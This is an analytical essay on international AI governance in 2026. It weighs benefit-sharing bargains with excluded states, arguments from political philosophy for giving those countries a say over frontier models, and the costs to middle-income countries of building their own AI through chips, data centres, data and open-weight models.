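They might refuse long before it happened. Suppose the benefit of 60 comes in two halves, one soon and one after the leader has pulled far ahead. If the first half has a 90% chance of being delivered and the second has a 30% chance, their expected values are 27 and 9. The total of 36 is less than 40, so the state stays out, even though it has good reason to trust the leader for the next few years.

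*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, analyses the same problem with a mathematical model. Two states can pay for research that brings them closer to a transformative form of AI, but neither knows how far away it is. The research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. In this model, the leading state cannot buy off the other with regular payments, because both know the payments will end once the other state is too far behind to compete. A single large payment in advance also fails, because the other state can take the money and keep racing.

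Sharing knowledge can work in cases where paying money does not. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older one, and in return the other state does no research of its own. The gap between them stays the same, so the other state can still threaten to race if the sharing stops. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

But whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the gap between the states. In one example, both states keep the bargain if one is two discoveries behind the other. If the trailing state is only one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race. The bargain ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, a discovery it does not share.

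Most excluded states are much further behind than that. In the model, a distant laggard often gives up without an agreement, so the leader has no reason to offer it anything. The main exception is a laggard whose research could cause accidents serious enough for the leader to want to prevent them. The countries best placed to trade restraint for benefits are therefore those that could build something dangerous, and they are rarely the poorest. Justen worries that some states might even speed up their AI programmes to have more to bargain with.

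Ghana isn't racing to build advanced AI, so it can't offer to stop. It could offer its vote in the United Nations, access to its market or minerals, or a promise not to host developers trying to avoid regulation elsewhere, but leading states may not give much in return. Some people would rather secure future benefits by giving recipients votes on decisions about AI, which they might keep even if they lost their other bargaining power.

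### When sharing technology makes a race more dangerous

Technology may be easier to promise than money, but sharing it can also narrow the gap between competitors. Dennis and colleagues warn that this might draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided, because it would have a better chance of winning. They cite *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper whose results are mixed.

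In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has one of three levels of knowledge, and in each round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More capable versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe.

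Winning gives a state a payoff of 0, a disaster lowers that payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by an amount between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Every state would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster, but a state that fears its rival considers losing almost as bad.

An example much simpler than the full model shows why enmity matters. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys a crude version now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing anyway. Let its enmity, *e*, be how bad it considers losing, on a scale where winning is 0 and a disaster is 1. The expected harm to the laggard is *e* if it waits and 0.1 + 0.7*e* if it deploys, so deploying is better for it whenever *e* is greater than one third. A laggard that thinks losing is half as bad as a disaster will therefore deploy, and one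 that thinks it is a quarter as bad will wait.

In the full model, sharing technology with a laggard could lower or raise the risk of disaster. A hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning cuts corners while it is behind. If sharing helps it catch up, it can deploy an equally capable version that it understands better, so the risk falls. A laggard that is less hostile, or whose crude technology has little chance of working, does not deploy until it catches up. Both states may then deploy, and the risk rises.

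The model contains no agreements or inspections, and the laggard catches up through its own research, so applying the results to gifts of technology is an inference. Stafford and colleagues make the same inference when they consider whether outside countries should help a laggard. They caution against reading the results as general advice to narrow or widen gaps. But their findings still hold when they add more competitors or assume that no level of knowledge is perfectly safe.

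Even gifts of safety research can do harm in this model, because a state may deploy a more powerful version of a technology once it is slightly safer. Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk. For a leading state choosing what to offer, money or medicine looks safer than chips, since neither directly narrows the technological gap and both might ease hostility. But money is also the benefit that a leader far ahead has least reason to keep providing. Stafford and Trager's bargain avoids some of this difficulty because the leader shares only older discoveries that it has already tested, and the gap stays the same.

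O'Keefe faces a similar difficulty in choosing benefits for Chips for Peace. A member that received chips or model weights to keep could leave the group and use them to build dangerous AI. API access would protect the group because the supplier can switch it off, but the recipient would have no protection against losing it. O'Keefe wants benefits that empower the recipient but remain safe if it breaks its promises, and he acknowledges that nobody has designed them yet.

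### What a signature shows

A government that signs an agreement has accepted its terms, which seems to answer the complaint that nobody consulted it. If Kenya takes the benefits and promises to follow the rules, it can hardly say later that foreigners imposed those rules.

David Hume thought that consent of this sort could mean very little. In 1748 he replied to philosophers who held that people accept their government's authority by staying in the country. He imagined a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on the ship would not show that the man accepted the captain's authority.

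A lack of good alternatives does not always make consent invalid, however. A patient with appendicitis may have to choose between surgery and death, but her agreement to the surgery is still valid. We would judge her agreement very differently if the surgeon had poisoned her and then offered to sell her the cure.

Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could do something like this with technology, by restricting a product that other countries would otherwise have bought on the market and then offering to relax the restriction in exchange for an agreement that mainly protects their own lead. Suppose the state whose own path was worth 40 faces new limits on chip exports that reduce this value to 20. The leading state then offers membership worth 30, with delivery certain. The restricted state gains 10 by signing, but this shows only that it prefers membership to the restrictions, since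 it is still 10 worse off than before they were imposed.

Defenders of the restrictions can reply that a country has no right to chips that could help someone cause a catastrophe. If that is true of the chips in question, 20 was the fair starting point and the offer is generous. But somebody has to decide which chips are that dangerous. If the leading state decides alone, the agreement depends on the same kind of decision that provoked the legitimacy complaint it was supposed to settle.

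American think tanks have openly discussed such bargains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in its advice on replacing President Biden's rule on chip exports, recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) proposed offering countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. This offer is more attractive than a threat to withhold chips, and a country might sensibly accept it. But the country could still end up relying on a foreign supplier for something it had planned to control.

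In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that sharing "may mirror dependency". They fear that benefit sharing designed to serve American strategy would further concentrate power around the United States and China and eventually exclude most other countries from AI governance. As a precedent, they cite global health, where developing countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually haven't received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products.

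Dependence can undermine an agreement that a country entered freely. Suppose the country joined when the benefit was worth 60 and its own path was worth 40. After years of using foreign AI, it has let its own programme decline until that path is worth 10. The leading state could now cut the benefit to 15, and the country would still do better to remain. Dennis and colleagues add that a state that breaks its promises could leave recipients more vulnerable than if it had never offered anything.

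O'Keefe's main protection against unfair terms is to involve the recipients in drafting them. He also suggests that, as cooperation on export controls becomes more important, members may want formal procedures to check the more powerful states when they act alone. Dennis and colleagues want poorer countries to take part in AI governance generally, including decisions about risk, and call for ways to hold donors to their commitments. These are good but partial replies, because a country gains much more from taking part in negotiations if it can do without a deal.

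For that reason, Wiaterek and Snoeij would begin with bargaining power. They suggest that India, which they call OpenAI's second-largest market, might be able to demand better terms and set an example for others. Competition would also strengthen a country's bargaining position. O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions, and thinks his group would have to be generous to compete. A country with two serious offers can more easily refuse either one, so its acceptance is better evidence that the terms are good. That choice would largely disappear under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, because the United States and China would enforce the same limits together.

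Even a country that signs an agreement freely consents only to what the agreement covers. A country that joined Chips for Peace would have agreed to regulate its own developers and control its own exports. If it had a fair part in writing the standards for releasing frontier models, it would have much less ground to object when an American company released a model that met them. A country that was simply paid to stop building its own AI would not have agreed to anything about American releases, and could object to them as strongly as before. States outside the group would lose access to chips under rules they had never agreed to.

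## The case that a say in decisions cannot be replaced

The United States has offered other countries a share of AI's benefits while refusing to share control over it. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about AI did not justify new structures of global governance. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that he said in the same speech that Washington wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the session that developing countries could not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), she also objected to those countries receiving standards they had little part in writing.

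People who share her view can agree that benefits matter a great deal. But they think a country could accept everything Kratsios offers and still have a valid complaint about who makes the decisions.

### What governments asked for in 2026

The Security Council met during the week when national leaders address the General Assembly, and *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects many of the speeches. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI would affect every state, so every state should have the chance to shape the rules for it. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said Africa must have a stake in the rules for developing and using AI, and linked this to the continent's minerals. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, also linked AI to minerals, including cobalt.

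Mottley bases the claim to a say on exposure to the results, while Lamola and Suminwa base it partly on what their countries contribute. Contribution is the weaker ground, because a buyer could in principle meet that claim by paying a fair price for the cobalt.

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, whereas five had done so four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports a similar count from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, of 135 leaders, up from three in 2017. Both figures measure interest in AI rather than demand for a vote. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, raised AI to argue against regulating it in advance, and India and Nigeria put more weight on developing and using the technology themselves.

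In July, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance said that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). They argued that communities in the Global South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but have no power to shape it or benefit from it. According to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*, they want a fairer division of both benefits and decision-making power. They made five main demands, none of which is for a vote on training or releasing frontier models: an end to what they call AI extractivism, larger duties for richer countries, accountability for companies, fairer rules on data, and publicly funded computing power.

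Governments were no more specific that month in Geneva, where nearly 170 states attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that, in their statements, governments agreed mainly on access to the technology. They said little about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace or security. So excluded states want a part in making the rules, but many seem to want the technology at least as much, and few have said what power they want over a particular model.

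António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has come closer to the legitimacy complaint. He opened the Geneva meeting by objecting to an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he called for a global framework for managing AI's risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year.

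Guterres also said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). But Gill had said before the summit that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Under this plan, Barbados might learn much more about a new model but would have no power to delay the model's release.

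### Unchecked power, used kindly

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to such power even when the people who hold it behave well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody dominates them. On his account, one party dominates another, even without interfering, if it can interfere in the other's choices and nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A kind master may never beat his slave, but he still dominates the slave, whose treatment depends on the master staying kind.

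In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit gives a less extreme example, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, lets her have nearly everything she wants, though he forbids macaroons. The law and customs of the time would let him be much stricter if he chose, so Pettit thinks she is not free.

Applied to frontier AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody should hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's important choices, even if they use it well.
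2. Frontier developers and their governments can interfere in this way with people in excluded states. For example, they can cut off a model that a country's hospitals rely on.
3. Nothing forces them to respect those people's interests as the people themselves see them.
4. They therefore dominate people in excluded states, and yearly payments would not change this, because they could stop the payments too.

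The second step is easier to defend for cutting off access than for releasing a dangerous model. Pettit counts an act as interference only if someone does it on purpose or could be held responsible for it as negligence. Washington deliberately suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. A company that releases a model after careful tests and later learns that criminals have misused it may not have interfered with anyone in Pettit's sense, though it probably has if it skipped the tests.

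Some benefits can reduce domination. Pettit describes two remedies: giving the weaker party enough resources to defend itself, and placing the stronger party under rules it does not control. Chips and model weights that a country can keep are resources of this kind, but access on a supplier's terms is not. Emrys Schoemaker of the United Nations University calls such an arrangement "dependency with better access" in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026).

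Mottley wants buyers to have more protection. In Barbados, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a frontier model in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of the sale. That would give Barbados real power over the models it buys, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from attacking its banks with a model Barbados never bought. To protect itself from that, a country needs some influence over the developer or the rules the developer must follow.

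A serious difficulty is that the influence would normally go to governments, which may not speak for their people. After DR Congo's 2018 presidential election, the *Financial Times* analysed leaked voting data and found that the official winner, Félix Tshisekedi, who still took office, had lost heavily. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, with nearly three quarters of the world's people living in the autocracies. People dominated by their own rulers do not become free when those rulers get a vote on AI, and the rulers might even use that vote to bargain for better surveillance software.

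Pettit takes this objection seriously. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), he argues that foreign states and multinational companies can dominate a people, but he is mainly concerned with states that represent their citizens. The objection therefore counts against giving every government a vote, but it does not make a Californian company's power over Congolese people more acceptable. It also has little force against giving a vote to Barbados, Ghana or Uruguay, where voters can remove the government.

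### Paid but not heard

Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher, is more concerned with what it means to leave someone out. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. People who live together need common rules, but they disagree about which rules treat everyone as equals. They are also biased, usually without noticing, because they understand their own lives and interests better than other people's. If a few people make all the rules, the rules will tend to suit them.

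Christiano adds that people must be able to see that others treat them as equals. When people disagree about which outcomes are fair, they cannot tell this from an outcome alone, but they can tell it from having an equal say, which anyone can check. To deny someone a say is to treat that person's judgement about their own interests as worth less than one's own.

Suppose a town offered its poorest residents free electricity for life if they gave up the right to vote in local elections. Some might accept, and they might be better off. But the other residents would then decide what was good for them, including whether free electricity was a fair exchange for the vote. Sharing the benefits of AI raises the same difficulty. If developers sent every adult in Malawi $500 a year, Malawians might think the sum far too small, or prefer less money and safer models. Under Christiano's argument, the developers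 have no special authority to settle these questions.

Richard Arneson, who judges political power by its results, might ask why a mother with a sick child should care about equal standing. Christiano can reply that she is as entitled as anyone else to weigh standing against medicine, without claiming that she should care more about standing. So a country could choose money over a seat without losing its standing, as long as the choice was free and it could reopen the question later. It would still be in a better position than if the leading state had made the choice for it.

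The largest problem with applying this argument to frontier AI comes from Christiano himself, who thinks an equal say is fair only among people with roughly equal stakes in the decisions. Citizens of one state usually have roughly equal stakes, because almost all of their basic interests depend on the same laws. In *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions* (2010), he doubts that stakes are roughly equal across the world as a whole, and he prefers fair agreements among democratic states to global democracy.

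Some AI decisions may be exceptions. If a system could cause a catastrophe that killed people everywhere, a farmer in Malawi would have as much at stake in its release as an engineer in San Francisco. But a slightly better coding assistant matters much more to the engineer. Christiano's argument therefore supports giving the farmer an equal say over the most dangerous systems and a smaller say, or none, over ordinary products.

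Equality between people is also different from equality between states. Barbados has about 280,000 people and India about 1.45 billion, so giving each country one vote would give a Barbadian roughly 5,000 times as much say as an Indian. Votes in proportion to population would remove this inequality, but China and India together would hold about a third of all votes, and Barbados would hold about one in 29,000. As a compromise, the European Union requires many of its decisions to have the support of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of its population.

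So anyone who defends one vote per state needs a reason other than the equality of persons, such as protecting small countries from large ones. But this objection is about how to divide the votes, and it doesn't support the present arrangement, in which an American voter has some influence, however slight, over the officials who can hold back a frontier model, while an Indian voter has none.

### Who counts as affected

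Mottley argues that every state should help shape the rules for AI because AI will affect every state. This is close to what philosophers call the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin gives one of the most careful accounts of it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts from the problem that somebody has to decide who belongs to a democratic group before it can vote, so the group cannot decide this by voting.

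In practice, borders usually determine who gets a say. Goodin thinks the best justification for this is that people who share a territory or a history tend to affect one another's interests. But if that is why they should decide together, then a person's claim to a say depends on being affected. Borders are only a rough way of identifying the people affected, and will leave some of them out.

Goodin then shows that the principle can't cover only the people a decision actually affects. If Americans held a referendum on giving Ghana a share of AI profits, Ghanaians would have a claim to vote only if the proposal passed, because a no vote would leave their situation unchanged. Nobody could know who was entitled to vote until the votes were counted. Goodin concludes that the principle must include everyone whom any possible result might affect. He accepts that this would give almost everyone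 in the world a vote on almost everything.

He also considers the less drastic alternative of limiting a group's decisions to those that do not affect outsiders. For frontier AI, that would mean letting Americans decide about American models only if the models could not seriously harm anyone abroad, which no developer can promise now.

Robert Nozick had already attacked the idea behind the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all four, but none should have a vote on whom she marries. Business affects outsiders in a similar way. A translator in Manila who loses her job to a better language model suffers a real loss, but so do bakers who lose customers to a better bakery, and they do not get a vote on whether it opens.

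This objection defeats the principle in its simplest form. But the suitors had no right to marry her, and people do have a right not to be put in serious danger by someone else's project. A narrower principle would give a say to people whose basic rights a decision might violate. It would give people in Manila a say over a model that could help someone start an epidemic there, but not over one that is only good at translation.

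Even the narrower principle may not require a vote. From the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The two governments agreed to send the dispute to a tribunal, which by 1941 had ordered Canada to pay damages and had set limits on the fumes. The farmers did not need a vote in Canada to get this result, but they did need a government strong enough to get Canada to a tribunal, and a tribunal whose ruling Canada would obey.

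Mottley wants AI companies to be answerable in a similar way. At the Barbados summit she agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A court could handle that case well if investigators could trace the agent. But payment cannot help people who have died, and a company might not survive to pay for a disaster that kills many people. If a harm would be irreversible, people need to influence the decision before the developer acts. A court could enforce limits in advance, as the Trail tribunal did, but the excluded countries would then want to help write them.

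### Why a vote can make a promise last

Even someone who cares only about material gain could have a reason to want the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give one in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), a mathematical model of why European elites gave political power to poorer citizens in the nineteenth century.

In the model, a rich minority holds all the power over a poor majority. The poor usually cannot organise, but occasionally, perhaps during a war or a depression, they could overthrow the rich. The rich would then like to promise higher taxes on themselves and payments to the poor for years to come. The poor have no reason to believe this promise, because the rich will still hold power once the danger passes and will have no reason to pay.

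A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose one year's payment is worth 1 to the poor, and they value each later year 10% less than the one before. A payment this year and every year after would be worth 10, of which 9 comes from future years. But the rich will pay only in years when the poor could revolt. If *q* is the chance of that in any future year, the promise is worth

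1 + 9*q*

Suppose also that a revolution would be worth 4 to the poor, after subtracting its costs. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the promise is worth only 1.9, so the poor revolt. If revolt is possible every other year, the promise is worth 5.5 and they accept it. If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor can set taxes themselves every year, even when they couldn't revolt, and can expect the full 10. The rich would rather lose some of their money through taxes than lose everything in a revolution.

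Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain extended the vote in stages from 1832, when the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to prevent a revolution. They also use it to explain why Germany's rulers could offer workers social insurance without handing over power. A strong socialist movement was a constant threat there, so workers had reason to believe the offer would last.

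Votes have also brought material gains where revolution was not at stake. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Grant Miller, 2008) found that after American states let women vote, local governments spent more on public health and child deaths fell by 8% to 15%.

The model implies that countries that can rarely threaten a leading state should trust its promises least, so they have the most to gain from a vote. But the rich in the model extend the vote because they are afraid. Malawi poses no comparable threat, so the model does not explain why Washington or Beijing would give it a vote.

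Countries with scarce minerals have more leverage. DR Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, stopped exporting it for several months in 2025 to raise the price. If such a country expects its leverage to fade, perhaps because manufacturers are finding substitutes, the model suggests it should ask now for lasting decision rights instead of a yearly payment.

A small share of the vote may change nothing, however. In the model, the poor are a majority, so they control taxes as soon as they can vote. But Britain's reform of 1832 left more than four in five men without a vote, and the poor gained little from it. A previously excluded state with one seat on a board that leading states dominate would be in a similar position.

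Small groups of new voters can sometimes make a difference when they want the same thing. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Thomas Fujiwara, 2015) studies Brazil's change from paper ballots to electronic machines. Many poorly educated voters had been filling in the paper ballots incorrectly, so officials discarded their votes. The machines in effect gave a vote to roughly a tenth of the electorate. Public spending moved towards health care, and less educated mothers had fewer underweight babies. Excluded states could have a comparable effect if they voted together, but their speeches in September suggest they often disagree about AI.

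The vote must also be hard to take away and cover the thing promised. The 2000 model assumes that the rich cannot cancel the reform, but a leading state can leave an international body, as the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. In the model, the power to tax made the promise believable, and a seat on a fund's board does not let poor countries tax the companies that pay into the fund.

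### How much say is enough

A single vote may be too little, and a veto for every country would let any one of them block everything, so supporters of a say need a standard in between. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging when international bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to make rules that others should respect.

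They reject the consent of states as a sufficient test, because a weak state may have no reasonable alternative to consenting and many governments do not represent their people. They also think it unrealistic to demand a worldwide democracy. Their own standard has three parts:

- Democratic states must consent to the institution, and must keep consenting as it operates.
- The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights, must bring benefits that no feasible alternative would provide, and must broadly follow its own rules and aims.
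- It must give outsiders reliable information about how it is doing, and they must be able to challenge its goals and the way it answers for its conduct.

By this standard, benefits help make an institution legitimate, but they are only one of several conditions. An AI body that greatly enriched poor countries would still fail the standard if it kept its safety tests secret or gave outsiders no way to dispute them.

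Buchanan and Keohane wrote about international institutions, so applying their test to a company or the White House stretches it. But the way frontier developers and Washington release models would clearly fail, because foreign democracies have not consented to the arrangement and have no formal way to challenge it. Guterres's framework would do better on information if it led to independent tests and public results, but it would do less for the right to challenge a decision unless developers had to respond to the findings. To pass the test, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, with the United States and China as the first members of its council, would need the continuing consent of other democracies and a way for them to contest its rulings.

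The standard requires more than consultation that the decision-maker can ignore, but less than a veto. For a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe abroad, a reasonable minimum might be that other countries can see the test results before release and object, and that a body with the power to delay the release while it considers their objections gives them a reasoned answer. They would also need to be free to leave the arrangement without losing the software that runs their hospitals. Pettit might accept this for most models, because in *Republicanism* he puts great weight on people's power to contest decisions as well as to vote. Christiano's argument seems to require more when everyone's life is equally at stake.

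Requiring the consent of democracies leaves out most people who live in autocracies, and it also leaves out China, which hosts many frontier developers. Buchanan and Keohane partly make up for this by giving a large role to journalists, campaigners and independent experts. The July statement from the two Southern coalitions is an example of people challenging the rules without waiting for their governments to do it.

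Using these rights also costs money. Schoemaker notes that some governments cannot afford to send anyone to negotiations, and that some delegations lack the expertise to follow a technical discussion. Gill, quoted in Global Issues, says rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A ministry with no AI specialists could receive the full test results for a new model and be unable to tell whether it should object. Barbados could share evaluators with its Caribbean neighbours, but someone would have to pay for their training and the computing power to run the tests.

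## The case for countries building their own AI

A country with its own AI engineers could judge a foreign model's test results for itself. It could also adapt the model, build a different one or refuse to use either. Some governments seem to want these abilities more than a payment or a vote. Developing countries have made similar demands before, for vaccine factories during the Covid-19 pandemic and for the right to enrich uranium.

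### What India, Nigeria and Bangladesh asked for

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that his government believes in "the right of each nation" to shape its own AI ecosystem. He said this included developing its own models and deciding how to deploy them, in line with its own goals, according to Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA* (2026).

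Two days earlier Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, had delivered a speech on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", he said, and he compared AI to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon can use to save a life. *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (Premium Times, 2026) lists Nigeria's investments in broadband, research institutions and start-ups, and invites other countries to work with young Nigerians. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the prime minister of Bangladesh, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

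The three governments want different things from rich countries. The United States could respect the right India claims by not interfering. Nigeria is looking for partners and investors. Bangladesh can get what it wants only if someone gives it technology or sells it technology cheaply.

Calls for countries to build their own AI differ from calls for common rules, and the two can conflict. At the same meetings, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release and shared standards. A convention that banned certain models would limit what India could build. And if every nation has a right to deploy AI according to its own goals, the United States could cite that right when Barbados asks for a say over an American release.

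A government can still want both. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reports that Jaishankar called for greater inclusion of the Global South in AI governance that same week. Tinubu's speech demanded two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with a veto for as long as other members have one, so his government clearly values votes, but it didn't ask for one over AI. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, came closest to combining the demands. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that he objected to hosting data centres while others made the decisions, and wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets".

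### Why ability might bring both benefits and influence

Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as control over technology in line with a people's own values, needs and strategic interests. Their definition rules out only "undue" outside control, so it allows imported chips and foreign software. It doesn't specify how much dependence is too much.

Countries that build their own AI may benefit more from it, because local developers have more reason to work on local problems. Most leading models work best in English, and a company in California may never work on a cassava disease or on software for clinics with unreliable internet. Some of the wages and profits would also stay in the country.

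The argument about influence is that a country with its own AI can refuse bad terms from a foreign supplier. If the supplier's AI services are worth 60 to the country and local engineers can run a weaker system worth 30, the country should refuse any demand that would leave it more than 30 worse off. With no local system, it might have to accept demands that leave it almost 60 worse off. The local system may therefore be worth maintaining even if it is rarely used, provided that the upkeep doesn't cost too much.

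This kind of influence is over the terms of a deal. Dennis and colleagues hope for broader influence, and suggest that countries taking part in the AI economy would gain technical skill and then some influence over how the technology develops. That is plausible for a country with a large industry, but less so for one with a few hundred engineers.

Dennis and colleagues also point out that the idea applies to peoples within a state, such as the Māori of New Zealand, who have their own movement for control over data about them. A government that trained a national model on Māori recordings without permission would make New Zealand more independent while reducing Māori control over that data.

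### Chips, power, data and people

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to producing them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China has tried hard to replace foreign suppliers, partly because of American export controls. But *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China's main chipmaker, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A middle-income country has little chance of doing better. Dennis and colleagues think it could more realistically package and assemble chips, or build and run data centres.

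A country can also buy chips, though so far most have gone to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, leaving about 18% for everyone else. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

Keeping up is expensive because the amount of computing power sold for AI is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, a country that bought 1% of the new computing power this year and the same amount three years later would see its share fall to about 0.06%.

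Data centres need land, water, reliable electricity and a lot of money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If costs scaled down evenly, which they may not, a centre a hundredth of that size would cost $380 million to build. Many middle-income countries could afford one, and those with plentiful hydropower or sunshine might run it cheaply. But most of their people might not be able to use it. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

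Data is easier for a country to hold. Some of the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), equivalent to about 128 million books. A small country cannot assemble that much on its own, but it can collect data that foreign companies lack, such as speech in its own languages, photographs of its crops and, with proper consent, its patients' records. One proposal is to put such data in a public trust, which would license it to developers for a percentage of their revenue.

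Skilled people are harder to keep, because top researchers at leading companies can earn more than $1 million a year, which a government would struggle to match. But a government doesn't need many such people to adapt existing models or test foreign ones.

A country such as Brazil or Indonesia could control its own data, run a few data centres and employ enough engineers to use them well. It would still depend on foreign chips, and it would have to decide how much model development to do itself.

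### What it costs to make a model

Frontier AI development costs far more than most governments can afford. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates, including those from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, with figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

| Developer | Period | What the money buys | Amount |
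|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2026 | All computing power (committed) | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | Computing power and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Computing power for research and development | About $5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | Computing power for research and development | $216 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | Computing power for research and development | $141 million |

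Anthropic's bill for those three months was not much less than Malawi's economy produces in a year.

A government that wants to build a frontier model would need to budget for much more than the final training run. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, an amount some governments could afford. But Denain and Wu estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

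A country that follows the leaders might avoid some of these experiments. It can read their publications, copy methods that worked, or train its own model on the answers their models give. If followers save money this way, final training runs should take up a larger share of research spending for them than for the leaders. The share was about 23% at MiniMax, which fits, but about 12% at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

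MiniMax may also have had help that a government could not count on. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A country using the same method would still need a foreign company to build the frontier model first, and that company would have good reason to block it.

### The shortcut of open weights

Most countries can avoid much of this expense by starting from an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download. A hospital in Mumbai that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records abroad or pay for each request. An order like the one the US government gave Anthropic in June could not cut off the hospital's access to the model.

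Local engineers can also change the model. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) offers Nigeria's N-ATLAS as an example for other countries. Its developers adapted Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to handle Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. They didn't have to pay for the original training, but the result still depends on a foreign company's choices.

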